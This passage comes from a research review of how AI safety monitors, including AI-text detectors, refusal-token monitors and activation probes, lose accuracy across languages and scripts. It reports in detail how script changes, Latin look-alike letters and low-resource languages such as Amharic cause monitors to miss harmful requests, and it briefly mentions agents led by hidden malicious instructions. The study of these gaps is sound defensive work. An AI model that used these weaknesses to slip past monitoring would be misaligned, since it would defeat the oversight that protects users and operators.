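Some evidence also favours these methods. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) used entropy over sampled answers to mark the false parts of a response and ranked highly in Basque, Italian and Hindi in a multilingual contest. The rankings compare it with its rivals in each language, so they don't show whether it worked equally well in every language.

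The most closely related evidence for input filters comes from detectors of AI-written text. Many of these detectors compute perplexity or related quantities over a finished text, as an input filter does over a message. AI text tends to be more predictable than human text, so these detectors flag low values, while an input filter flags high ones.

### Kazakh in two alphabets

People write Kazakh in Cyrillic today, but Kazakhstan is officially moving to a Latin alphabet, so researchers can test a detector on the same passages in both scripts. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, collected 3,811 passages that were online before ChatGPT's release and 5,597 that nine AI models wrote, continued, edited or translated. A program then converted 503 human-written and 398 AI-written test passages into the 2021 version of the Latin alphabet.

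Two of the methods, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, need no training examples of AI text. Binoculars divides the average surprise of a text by the average surprise of a second model's predictions at the same positions. Both averages use the same tokens, so the token count cancels out. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of each token with those of the alternatives at its position. Ozaman also trained two text classifiers, XLM-R and mDeBERTa, on Kazakh examples. It set all thresholds using human-written Cyrillic text, with a target of 1% false positives.

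| Detector | AUROC, Cyrillic | AUROC, Latin | AI text caught, Cyrillic | AI text caught, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, with Gemma 4 | 0.931 | 0.346 | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, with a Kazakh version of mGPT | 0.849 | 0.480 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| XLM-R classifier | 0.998 | 0.875 | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| mDeBERTa classifier | 0.998 | 0.384 | 99.0% | 0.0% |

Binoculars' AUROC of 0.346 is worse than guessing because the detector usually rated the human passages as more machine-like than the AI passages. XLM-R still ranked most Latin passages correctly, but its scores had shifted so far that no AI passage reached the threshold. Of the 20 detectors that Ozaman ran without any treatment of script, 17 caught at most 0.5% of the AI text in Latin letters. The other three caught more only by also flagging 15% to 85% of the human text.

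Script canonicalization repaired most of this failure. A rule-based program converted the Latin text back to Cyrillic before the detectors scored it, which raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.346 to 0.917. After conversion, the mDeBERTa classifier caught 99.0% of the AI text, up from none, and flagged only 0.4% of the human text. The detectors had not changed, so their failure came from the script of the passages.

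Tokenization is only one possible cause of the difference in scores between scripts. Models have also seen very little Kazakh in the 2021 Latin alphabet. And the probability-based detectors score only the first 512 tokens, so they may miss the end of a passage in the version that uses more tokens per word. The test doesn't separate these causes, but it does show that cancelling out the token count, as Binoculars does, isn't enough to make a score independent of script.

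The study also compares the original mGPT with a Kazakh version that has the same architecture and tokenizer but extra training on Kazakh. On Cyrillic text, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.849 with the Kazakh version and 0.808 with the original. The extra training therefore helped slightly without any change in how text was split, but at the 1% threshold both versions caught about 10% of the AI text. The choice of scoring model made a much larger difference. On Cyrillic text, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.931 with Gemma 4 and 0.509 with Qwen3-4B, though these models differ in tokenizer, size and training data.

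Ozaman kept false positives low by calibrating probability-based detectors on human Kazakh text. Each of these detectors flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human passages in the main comparison. Five public classifiers trained on English flagged up to 81.4% of human passages at their default settings. With thresholds set on Kazakh text, none of these classifiers caught more than 1.3% of the AI text. False positive rates also varied with passage length, even within one script. Binoculars with Gemma 4 flagged 0.8% of full human passages but 3.0% of 50-word excerpts.

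Ozaman also trained mDeBERTa on both scripts, using a program to convert a quarter of the training passages to Latin letters and add look-alike letters to a fifth. The model then reached an AUROC of 0.998 on Latin text with no conversion of the text. Similarly, the Bangla guard worked in every written form once its developers had trained it on all of them. Mixed letters cause a milder version of the same problem. When Latin look-alikes replaced 10% of the eligible Cyrillic letters, Binoculars caught 12.5% of AI passages instead of 49.1%. Look-alike folding here has to turn Latin letters into Cyrillic ones, the reverse of what an English pipeline does. Flagging Latin look-alikes would be a mistake because 6.7% of the human test passages contain them.

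Ozaman released a detector that combines conversion to Cyrillic, a trained classifier and Binoculars, with thresholds that depend on text length. On test data, it flags 0.9% of human passages and catches 85.2% of text from the models in its training data, but only 61.3% of text from two models built for Kazakh. Ozaman chose this combination after seeing test results, so the estimates from separate development data are less biased. On that data, the detector flagged 1.5% of human passages and caught 89.0% of text from the models in its training data.

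The success of canonicalization probably doesn't extend to informal Latin spelling. A program produced all the Latin passages by fixed rules, and reversing those rules restored 96.1% of words exactly. The romanized Bangla described earlier was much harder to convert back. In a final check, Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 of the 52 human passages to be valid examples. Most of the others broke off or contained errors, so the false-positive rates describe web text with such flaws rather than clean student writing.

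### Luminol-AIDetect in 18 languages

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) compares each text with a shuffled version of itself in an attempt to cancel out differences between languages. It shuffles the sentences, or the words if the text has only one sentence, and computes the perplexity before and after with a small model, GPT-Neo. La Cava and Tagarelli expect shuffling to disturb AI text more than human text. The detector turns the two perplexities into five numbers, such as their difference and their ratio, checks whether each is more typical of human or AI text, and classifies the text by majority vote.

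They tested it on news articles in 18 languages. These are the shares of AI text that each method missed in nine of them:

| Language (script) | Luminol-AIDetect | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Spanish (Latin) | 0.7% | 24.3% | 28.3% |
| Dutch (Latin) | 10.0% | 93.3% | 55.0% |
| Hungarian (Latin) | 21.3% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Slovenian (Latin) | 51.3% | 100% | 81.3% |
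| Russian (Cyrillic) | 0.0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Greek (Greek) | 0.0% | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 0.0% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Chinese (Chinese) | 12.9% | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Across all 18 languages, Luminol-AIDetect missed 8.7% on average, Binoculars 82.3% and Fast-DetectGPT 58.0%. La Cava and Tagarelli attribute the older methods' failures to tokenization. They argue that text in non-Latin scripts, or in Latin script with many accented letters, splits into more tokens, which makes the probabilities less stable. They did not test this explanation, which would require counting the tokens or changing how the text is split while keeping the model and text the same.

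The results only partly fit this explanation. Binoculars missed 93.3% of the AI text in Dutch, which has few accents, and all of it in Hungarian, Slovak and Slovenian. Fast-DetectGPT missed less in Russian than in Dutch. Luminol-AIDetect did worst in Slovenian and missed none of the AI text in Arabic, Greek or the three Cyrillic-script languages. A shortage of training text in the smaller European languages would explain some of these failures equally well.

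In another experiment, which wasn't designed to address this question, La Cava and Tagarelli replaced GPT-Neo with GPT-2, which uses the same tokenizer but is smaller and was trained on less varied, more English-centred text. The detector got worse, particularly in the multilingual test. Splitting can't explain that drop, because it was the same for both models.

Thresholds may also explain some of the misses. Binoculars flagged at most 1.3% of human articles in any language, and none in most languages, as would be expected if all scores in those languages moved toward the human end of the scale. Without an AUROC for each language, it isn't clear how many misses a separate threshold for each language would have prevented.

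### A character-level method without a tokenizer

A gap between scripts can appear even without a tokenizer. Nemecek and colleagues studied watermarks that swap some characters for look-alikes or insert invisible ones. A secret key determines the changes, and a detector later checks for them using the key and the original text. The method doesn't split text into tokens or use a model's probabilities.

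One study measured how many hidden bits a character can carry on average. A character with k possible forms carries log₂ k bits, so one with eight forms carries three. To keep the content the same across languages, the study used 1,012 sentences translated by people into 40 language varieties, which together use 24 scripts.

English can carry 7.09 bits per character and Khmer 2.14. Script accounts for 96% of the variation between the 40 language varieties. Latin letters have many full-width and mathematical variants in Unicode, while the scripts of South and Southeast Asia have almost none. Chinese, Japanese and Korean carry about half as many bits per character as languages in Latin script, and the gap is wider per sentence because they need fewer characters for the same sentence.

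Copying and pasting can strip out invisible characters, which widens the gap between languages. Once those characters are gone, the detector needs about two characters of English or Persian to find the watermark, but 93 of Lao.

The study also compared languages within and across scripts to separate the effect of script from that of the amount of digital text and data available in a language. Languages with more resources did not have a noticeably higher capacity among the 11 in Latin script, but they did across scripts, because languages with few resources tend to use scripts with few look-alikes. The 96% figure is limited by the sample, in which 20 of the 24 scripts have only one language, but the mechanism is clear from the Unicode tables. A difference between scripts therefore does not by itself show that tokenization is the cause.

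### Refusal words

The monitors described so far score existing text, but another type uses the probabilities for the first token of the model's answer. Models trained to refuse harmful requests word their refusals very uniformly in English. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". According to *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after a harmful request, while its first tokens after harmless requests vary much more.

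*Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) describes a monitor that adds up the probabilities that the answer will start with a refusal token, such as "Sorry", "Cannot" or "I", and flags the request if the sum is above a threshold. The sum can be useful even when the model complies, since a small probability of refusing may still be much larger than for a harmless request. The monitor needs almost no extra compute, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

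However, refusals depend on more than a few words. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for tokens that were more probable in a safety-trained Qwen2.5 model than in the version without that training. The top ten include "I", "can" and "cannot". When the researchers raised the scores of the top 50 tokens, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking those tokens instead raised the share from 33.5% to only 41.5%, so most harmful requests still failed. A monitor with a short list of refusal words can miss refusals in other wording, even in English.

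If the model is about to answer in Russian, a refusal may start with Извините ("sorry") or Я ("I"). English refusal tokens then have a probability near zero for both harmful and harmless requests, so the monitor detects nothing unusual. This problem depends on the language of the answer, not the language of the request. Datta and colleagues found that their models often responded in English to questions in other languages, and wrote prompts to prevent it. Those English answers would be easier for a monitor that checks only English tokens.

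Translating a monitor's list of refusal words works only if refusals start with a different token from other answers. In a tokenizer that splits Amharic into bytes, a refusal and a recipe can both begin with the byte E1. The probability of E1 would be close to 1 before either answer, so it would not indicate which was coming.

Longer lists have the same limitation. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the 500 tokens whose first-position probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless questions. A new question counts as harmful if its values for these tokens are close to those of known harmful questions. To use the list with a different model, the method converts each token to text, splits that text with the new model's tokenizer and keeps the first meaningful piece. "Danger" and "dangerous" can then become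 the same token, so the method gives duplicates less weight.

This procedure carries spellings from one tokenizer to another, but it doesn't translate them. With a translated list, words in a heavily split script could be reduced to the same few byte tokens, leaving little for the weights to correct. No one seems to have published a test of a refusal-token monitor on answers in another script. Computing the probability of a whole refusal phrase instead of its first token could help, but it takes several prediction steps per phrase, so the monitor would no longer run with almost no extra computation.

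## Probes that read internal activations

A probe scores a model's hidden states before the model starts its answer, so it needs no list of refusal words in any language. But developers usually train probes on English examples, so a probe will work in Amharic only if a harmful Amharic request produces hidden states like those of a harmful English one. Researchers disagree about how similar these hidden states are for languages with little training data.

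### From a prompt to a score

The simplest probes use averages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, run a model on harmful and harmless prompts and record the hidden state h of each prompt's last token at one layer. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful average and scale the difference to length 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

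A new prompt with hidden state h scores h·v, which measures how far h lies in the harmful direction. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 4) for harmful prompts and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the hidden state (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, which lies between the harmless average of 1.2 and the harmful average of 6.2. With a threshold of 4, the probe does not flag this prompt.

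Many probes instead use logistic regression to learn the weights and constant described earlier from labelled examples. Logistic regression can assign small weights to numbers that vary for reasons unrelated to harm. But a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so with only a few hundred prompts, the regression can fit chance features of those prompts. Researchers limit this by penalizing large weights.

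Movement of the hidden states at right angles to a linear probe's direction does not change the probe's score. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. A change of script could likewise move the hidden states a long way without harming a probe, though even a small movement along the probe's direction could change every score.

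### Fragmentation and the last token

In a chat model, the last token before the answer usually belongs to the template around the user's message, so it is the same token whatever language the user writes in. Its hidden state holds information about the request only because the attention mechanism passes that information forward from earlier tokens.

Heavy splitting could weaken the information a probe reads. If the tokenizer cuts an Amharic word into single bytes, the model has a fixed number of layers in which to reassemble the word and carry its meaning to the last position. The meaning might arrive at a later layer than it does in English, and a probe built for the layer used in English would miss it. If the word was too rare in the training data, the model might never assemble its meaning.

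A probe can average the hidden states of all tokens instead, as the simplest Gemini probe does. This makes it less dependent on the last position, but many of the hidden states averaged for an Amharic prompt come from byte tokens that carry little meaning by themselves.

### Harmfulness scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested whether harmfulness can still be read from a model's activations in languages where models often fail to refuse. They used Google Translate to extend PolyRefuse, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, to 23 languages, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. Ten languages each had more than 1%, and six each had less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

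Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource group, so they weren't just failing to respond. Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell less, from 94.5% to 70.3%, than Qwen's, which fell from 85.6% to 28.8%.

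The researchers then computed one harmfulness direction per model from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst one. In several languages, the score separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but the model still answered most of the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues conclude that many of these failures occur because the models don't act on a harmfulness signal in their hidden states.

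A probe could flag a harmful request that the model itself would answer. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so a threshold set on high-resource languages would miss more harmful prompts in low-resource ones.

### The effect of a shift on a fixed threshold

An invented example shows how much a shift in probe scores matters. English scores form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. An operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of harmless English prompts. In another language, the curves have the same shape but are centred on -1 and 2.

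| | English | Other language, same threshold | Other language, threshold 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of harmless scores | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Centre of harmful scores | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 75% | 37% | 75% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 0.04% | 1% |

For two bell curves of equal width, AUROC depends only on the distance d between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Tsatsos gives the formula, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function:

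AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

The mean scores for harmful and harmless prompts are 3 standard deviations apart in both languages, so AUROC is Φ(2.12), or 0.98, in both. At the English threshold, the probe also flags fewer harmless prompts in the other language, so users would have little reason to complain. Lowering the threshold by the size of the drop in scores restores the English detection and false-positive rates. If the scores rose by 1 instead, the probe would catch 95% of harmful prompts at the English threshold but flag 9% of harmless ones.

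### Resetting the threshold with local examples

Aziz and colleagues tried this repair by keeping the high-resource direction and choosing a new threshold for each low-resource language from a few labelled prompts in that language. One or two harmful prompts and as many harmless ones were often enough to improve the F1 score on new prompts. With so few examples, this usually worked better than computing a new direction from the same prompts, which suggests that the threshold was a larger problem than the direction.

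They also built a classifier that combines ten directions from the high-resource languages using logistic regression. When they added examples from one low-resource language to its training data, Gemma's classifier did almost as well on the other five languages (average F1 of 0.908) as on that language (0.912). Llama's did much worse on the others (0.628 against 0.804). The results followed no stable pattern by script or language family, but this test was unlikely to find an effect of script because only Swahili and Yoruba share a script.

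With 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from each target language, the classifier still labelled about 9% of harmful prompts harmless with Gemma, 15% with Qwen and 32% with Llama. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the team steered the model toward refusal by adding the harmfulness direction to its hidden states. Refusal of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%.

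A monitor that blocks flagged requests directly would avoid many of the remaining failures. Qwen's classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts, but the model still answered most of the flagged prompts after steering. Local examples mattered most for Llama. Steering without them narrowed the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from 26.6 points to 19.0, while steering with them widened it to 41.5.

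The classifier also worked on harmful prompts from IndoSafety, a dataset of prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. After calibration on one harmful and one harmless example, the best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 with Qwen, 0.90 with Gemma and 0.71 with Llama. However, the harmless prompts in this test again came from PolyRefuse and were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones.

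### Hard negatives in nine languages

PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions such as a request for three health tips. These prompts differ from requests for help with a crime in topic, wording and often length, so a probe can easily separate the two groups without detecting harm.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) compares easy negatives with hard ones. The easy set combines harmful requests with Alpaca instructions. The hard set is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts containing alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts using the same words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. (The paper describes the 200 prompts as safe too, but labels them harmful, as XSTest does.) Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.69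 on the easy set and 0.53 on the hard one.

For each set, Balani and Panda trained a logistic-regression probe on the last-token hidden states of English prompts. They chose the layer that worked best in English, then applied the probe unchanged to machine translations in nine languages. They did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

| Language | Qwen2.5, easy | Qwen2.5, hard | Aya Expanse, easy | Aya Expanse, hard |
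|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
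| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the probes work nearly as well in Telugu and Swahili as in English, which agrees with the results of Aziz and colleagues. With hard negatives, AUROC stays above 0.93 in the first seven languages and falls to about 0.8 or less in the last three. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic on Qwen2.5 is 0.496 to 0.601, so that probe may be no better than guessing.

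If the scores for unsafe prompts and hard negatives each follow a bell curve, these AUROCs can be converted into rough detection rates. At a threshold that flags 1% of the hard negatives, a probe with AUROCs like those for Qwen2.5 would catch about 87% of the unsafe prompts in French, 41% in Hindi, 12% in Telugu, 11% in Swahili and 2% in Amharic. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but even the modest drop in AUROC for Hindi could mean many more missed prompts at a strict threshold.

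Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their results support a narrower claim, because two features of the experiment could also lower the scores.

Balani and Panda trained each probe on all 450 English prompts in a set and tested it on translations of the same 450. The probe can therefore succeed partly by fitting features of individual prompts, as long as the model's hidden states for a prompt and its translation are similar. This would help much more in French than in Amharic. Tsatsos kept whole types of XSTest prompt out of training and got AUROCs of only 0.88 to 0.93 in English, though with different models and an average over the last eight tokens. Some of the collapse in languages such as Amharic may come from the loss of this similarity between a prompt and its translation, rather than from a loss of information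 about harmfulness in particular.

The other is translation, which matters more for hard negatives because their meaning can depend on one word. If a translator renders "kill" in the question about the Python process with a verb used only for living things, the safe prompt becomes nonsense or a threat. Balani and Panda translated with a small version of Meta's NLLB-200. In the Urdu study described earlier, NLLB-200's translations changed labels more often than Google's did.

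They checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and using chrF, which goes up to 100, to measure how many short runs of characters overlapped with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but on Qwen2.5 AUROC fell from easy to hard negatives by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The similar chrF scores are good evidence that poor translation in general isn't the explanation. They can't rule out wrongly literal translations, since the wrong verb for "kill" would probably come back into English as "kill" and leave the score unchanged.

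The findings of Aziz and colleagues and of Balani and Panda are compatible if hidden states for text in low-resource languages carry only enough information to separate a request for a weapon from a request for health tips, but not a dangerous use of a word from a harmless one. A probe could then work on most ordinary traffic and still fail on messages about medicine, security or crime, where alarming words are common.

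### Fertility and the drop in AUROC

Balani and Panda also tested whether probe performance drops most in the languages whose words are split into the most tokens. They measured fertility as tokens in the translated prompts per word of the English originals, so their figures are closer to token premiums than to tokens per word of the language itself.

| Language | Qwen2.5, tokens per English word | Qwen2.5, drop in AUROC | Aya Expanse, tokens per English word | Aya Expanse, drop in AUROC |
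|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 1.07 | 0.035 | 1.15 | 0.023 |
| Hindi | 5.34 | 0.069 | 3.93 | 0.019 |
| Amharic | 5.16 | 0.416 | 8.06 | 0.365 |
| Telugu | 8.19 | 0.208 | 9.19 | 0.173 |

Across all nine languages, higher fertility went with a larger drop. The drop also varied with resource level, which is closely related to fertility, so the researchers computed partial correlations. These measure how closely two quantities vary together after removing the variation that other quantities predict.

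| Correlation with the drop in AUROC | Qwen2.5 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility alone | 0.59 (p = 0.093) | 0.72 (p = 0.029) |
| Resource level, controlling for chrF | 0.70 (p = 0.038) | 0.71 (p = 0.032) |
| Resource level, controlling for chrF and fertility | 0.28 (p = 0.465) | 0.42 (p = 0.261) |
| Fertility, controlling for chrF and resource level | 0.56 (p = 0.118) | 0.55 (p = 0.128) |

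After accounting for fertility, the correlation with resource level is much smaller and no longer significant. The correlation with fertility remains larger, but it isn't significant either. With only nine languages and two correlated factors, the method has little power to separate their effects. The main cause could be splitting, scarce data, or both.

On Qwen2.5, Hindi takes slightly more tokens than Amharic but loses only a sixth as much AUROC, so splitting alone does not explain the losses. A likely reason is that Qwen2.5 was trained on far more Hindi and learned to assemble Hindi words from their pieces, though Balani and Panda did not test this.

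Swahili, by contrast, has a large drop even though it uses Latin letters and needs fewer tokens than Amharic. Its drop of 0.204 on Qwen2.5 almost equals that of Telugu, the most heavily split language in the test, and on Aya Expanse its drop is larger than Telugu's. Heavy splitting is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large drop.

Two technical choices add uncertainty. Balani and Panda ran both models compressed to four bits per weight, which slightly distorts the hidden states and might do more damage where the signal is already weak. They also probed every language at the layer that worked best for English (layer 23 on Qwen2.5 for hard negatives). If splitting text into many tokens delays the signal by a few layers, they would measure a loss even though a probe at a later layer could recover the signal.

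### Localized prompts and three Cyrillic languages

Two other 2026 studies found weak signals in low-resource languages even without hard negatives built to match the harmful prompts. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) used harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations, then wrote a second version of each prompt to fit local culture and ways of speaking. These prompts avoid some of the problems of raw machine translation.

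For each language, the researchers took the difference between the average harmful and harmless hidden states. They then measured how much of it points in the direction of the English difference, as a percentage of the English difference's length. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language retained less than 10% of the English signal. Swahili on Llama retained 27%. The localized prompts gave similar results to the literal ones, so unfamiliar cultural references were not the main cause of the low retention.

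A probe can still work when its percentage is low. If the distance between harmful and harmless scores shrinks to a tenth of its size but their spread shrinks equally, AUROC stays the same. Negative values are more serious because they mean harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found negative values for literal Swahili prompts on Qwen2.5 (−1.1%) and Amharic ones on Llama (−7.4%).

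These values are hard to reconcile with the high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues report for the same languages. The studies used different prompts, and one derived the direction from English alone while the other used ten languages. Aziz and colleagues also chose the layer for each model where the direction had the strongest effect on refusal, while Oppong and colleagues compared all models at the same layer.

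Oppong and colleagues name token splitting as a possible source of distortion, especially in Amharic, where Qwen2.5 also produced corrupted text. A script that splits into bytes can't be the only cause, because Twi and Hausa use Latin letters, and Hausa retained at most 1% of the English signal on each of the three models with literal prompts.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) compares Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which are all written in Cyrillic. In Qwen2.5-14B, harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters in these languages than in English. The separation score for Belarusian was about half the English score, and the scores for Bashkir and Tajik were less than a quarter of it. Belarusian is close to Russian, so the model probably had more related text to learn from. Cyrillic alone can't explain the differences among the three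 languages, but tokenization might contribute. Bashkir and Tajik have letters that Russian lacks, so the tokenizer may split their words differently, but Ivanova did not count tokens.

The signal in Bashkir also resembled the English one most closely at layers later than the one used for the comparison, which would fit with recognition taking longer. In Tajik, the closest resemblance was at earlier layers, which doesn't fit that explanation. These layer differences need confirmation, because the study covers one model and uses machine translations that Ivanova checked through her knowledge of related languages. But they suggest that a probe fixed at the best English layer can underestimate how much information the model holds.

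### Choosing layers where languages align

One response is to choose the layer by how similarly it represents different languages. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, score each layer with English sentences e₁ to e_N and their translations l₁ to l_N:

U = average similarity of e_i and l_i − average similarity of e_i and l_j, for i ≠ j

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If translations have an average similarity of 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.3, the layer scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Without the subtraction, a layer that gave every sentence nearly the same vector would score close to 1.

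In Llama 3.3 70B, the score was highest at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens at that layer and trained a small neural network, called OmniGuard, on the averages. The training data consisted of 2,800 examples translated into about half of the study's 73 languages and artificial encodings. To test the choice of layer, they trained the same kind of classifier at other depths and measured accuracy on four sets of toxic and harmless text.

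| Layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64.4% |
| 57 (most similar across languages) | 73.4% |
| 75 | 68.3% |
| Last | 59.1% |

The gains of 5 points over layer 75 and 14 points over the last layer support the method, although the team compared only four layers. OmniGuard averaged 86.2% accuracy over 53 natural languages. On languages and encodings outside its training data, it averaged 81.9%, against 75.1% for a PolyGuard model that the team retrained on the same languages as OmniGuard.

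However, most of the translated test sets contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the detection rate. On the two that also contain harmless text, the original PolyGuard was slightly more accurate than OmniGuard (78.3% against 76.7% on one, and 76.5% against 75.1% on the other). Neither set consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, like those in XSTest.

OmniGuard tended to do better in languages where Llama was better at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may fail if the model doesn't understand the language. Choosing a different layer can help when the English layer lacks information the probe needs, but only if another layer contains it. A layer with a good average score across all languages can still fail in a few of them, so developers would need to check the score for each language separately.

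### Thresholds and error rates across languages

A new threshold corrects a shift that affects harmful and harmless scores equally, but it can't correct an overlap between them. If the harmful curve in the earlier example moved down to 1 while the harmless curve stayed at 0, AUROC would fall to 0.76. At 1% false positives, the probe would catch only 9% of harmful prompts, and lowering the threshold to catch more would also flag more harmless prompts.

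*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports overlap that doesn't involve a change of language. Its probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on easy comparisons, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. At the original thresholds, they flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless prompts. Choosing new thresholds from other matched pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33. If the hidden states for Amharic hard negatives overlap as much as Balani and Panda's results suggest, no local threshold would help there either, and developers would need a different probe, a better-trained model or a separate guard.

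Where the shift is the main problem, the operator has to measure it in each language, because a threshold that gives the intended error rate in one setting often doesn't in another. This happens even within English. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, where scores were lower. One of the Kazakh classifiers described earlier had the same problem across scripts.

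The broadest evidence across languages comes from a different kind of classifier. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among written options and gives a probability for each. Jev had to identify the purpose of the same short requests, such as asking about the weather, in 52 regional language varieties. Brom set a probability threshold in American English so that at least 95% of the answers above it would be correct, then used it in the other 51 varieties. Accuracy above the threshold reached 95% in only 8 of them.

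Jev's probabilities were well calibrated on average in every language, so answers given a probability of 0.9, for example, were right about 90% of the time. The average gap between stated probability and accuracy was at most 0.03. The threshold still failed because it had little margin. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were correct, 1.2 points above the target, and every language that lost at least that much accuracy missed the target. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) makes a related distinction for probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. It measures ranking separately from calibration, because a probe can rank examples well while being consistently overconfident.

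Local calibration helped in Brom's study. For Laya, an open model of the same kind, a simple threshold chosen in each language met the 95% target in 3 of 51 languages. A stricter statistical method raised this to 35, but Laya then answered a median of only 45 in every 1,000 requests and left the rest undecided. These models don't detect harm or read another model's hidden states, so the exact numbers won't carry over to safety probes. Safety probes would still face the same problem, because any fixed threshold with a small margin fails when accuracy or scores change by more than that margin.

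How many local examples a probe needs depends on the error rate that the operator wants to guarantee. Aziz and colleagues needed only a few because they chose the threshold with the best F1 score and did not try to guarantee a low false-positive rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number m of independent harmless examples for showing, with 95% confidence, that a threshold flags at most a share α of harmless cases:

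m ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − α)

If an operator tests 59 random harmless messages and none score above the threshold, they can rule out a false-positive rate higher than 5% with 95% confidence. If the threshold flagged 5% of harmless messages, the chance that all 59 would stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Ruling out a rate higher than 1% takes 299 messages with none flagged, and ruling out a rate higher than 0.1%, the rate used in the comparison of Anthropic's classifiers, takes 2,995.

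These are minimums for each language, and meeting them does not show how many harmful messages the probe catches. In one of Gao's tests, on AI agents that read text with hidden malicious instructions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20%, because the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

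The examples also have to resemble what users write, so 299 translated Hindi messages in Devanagari could not support a false-positive limit for Hindi typed in Latin letters.

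## What changes inside a model when only the script changes

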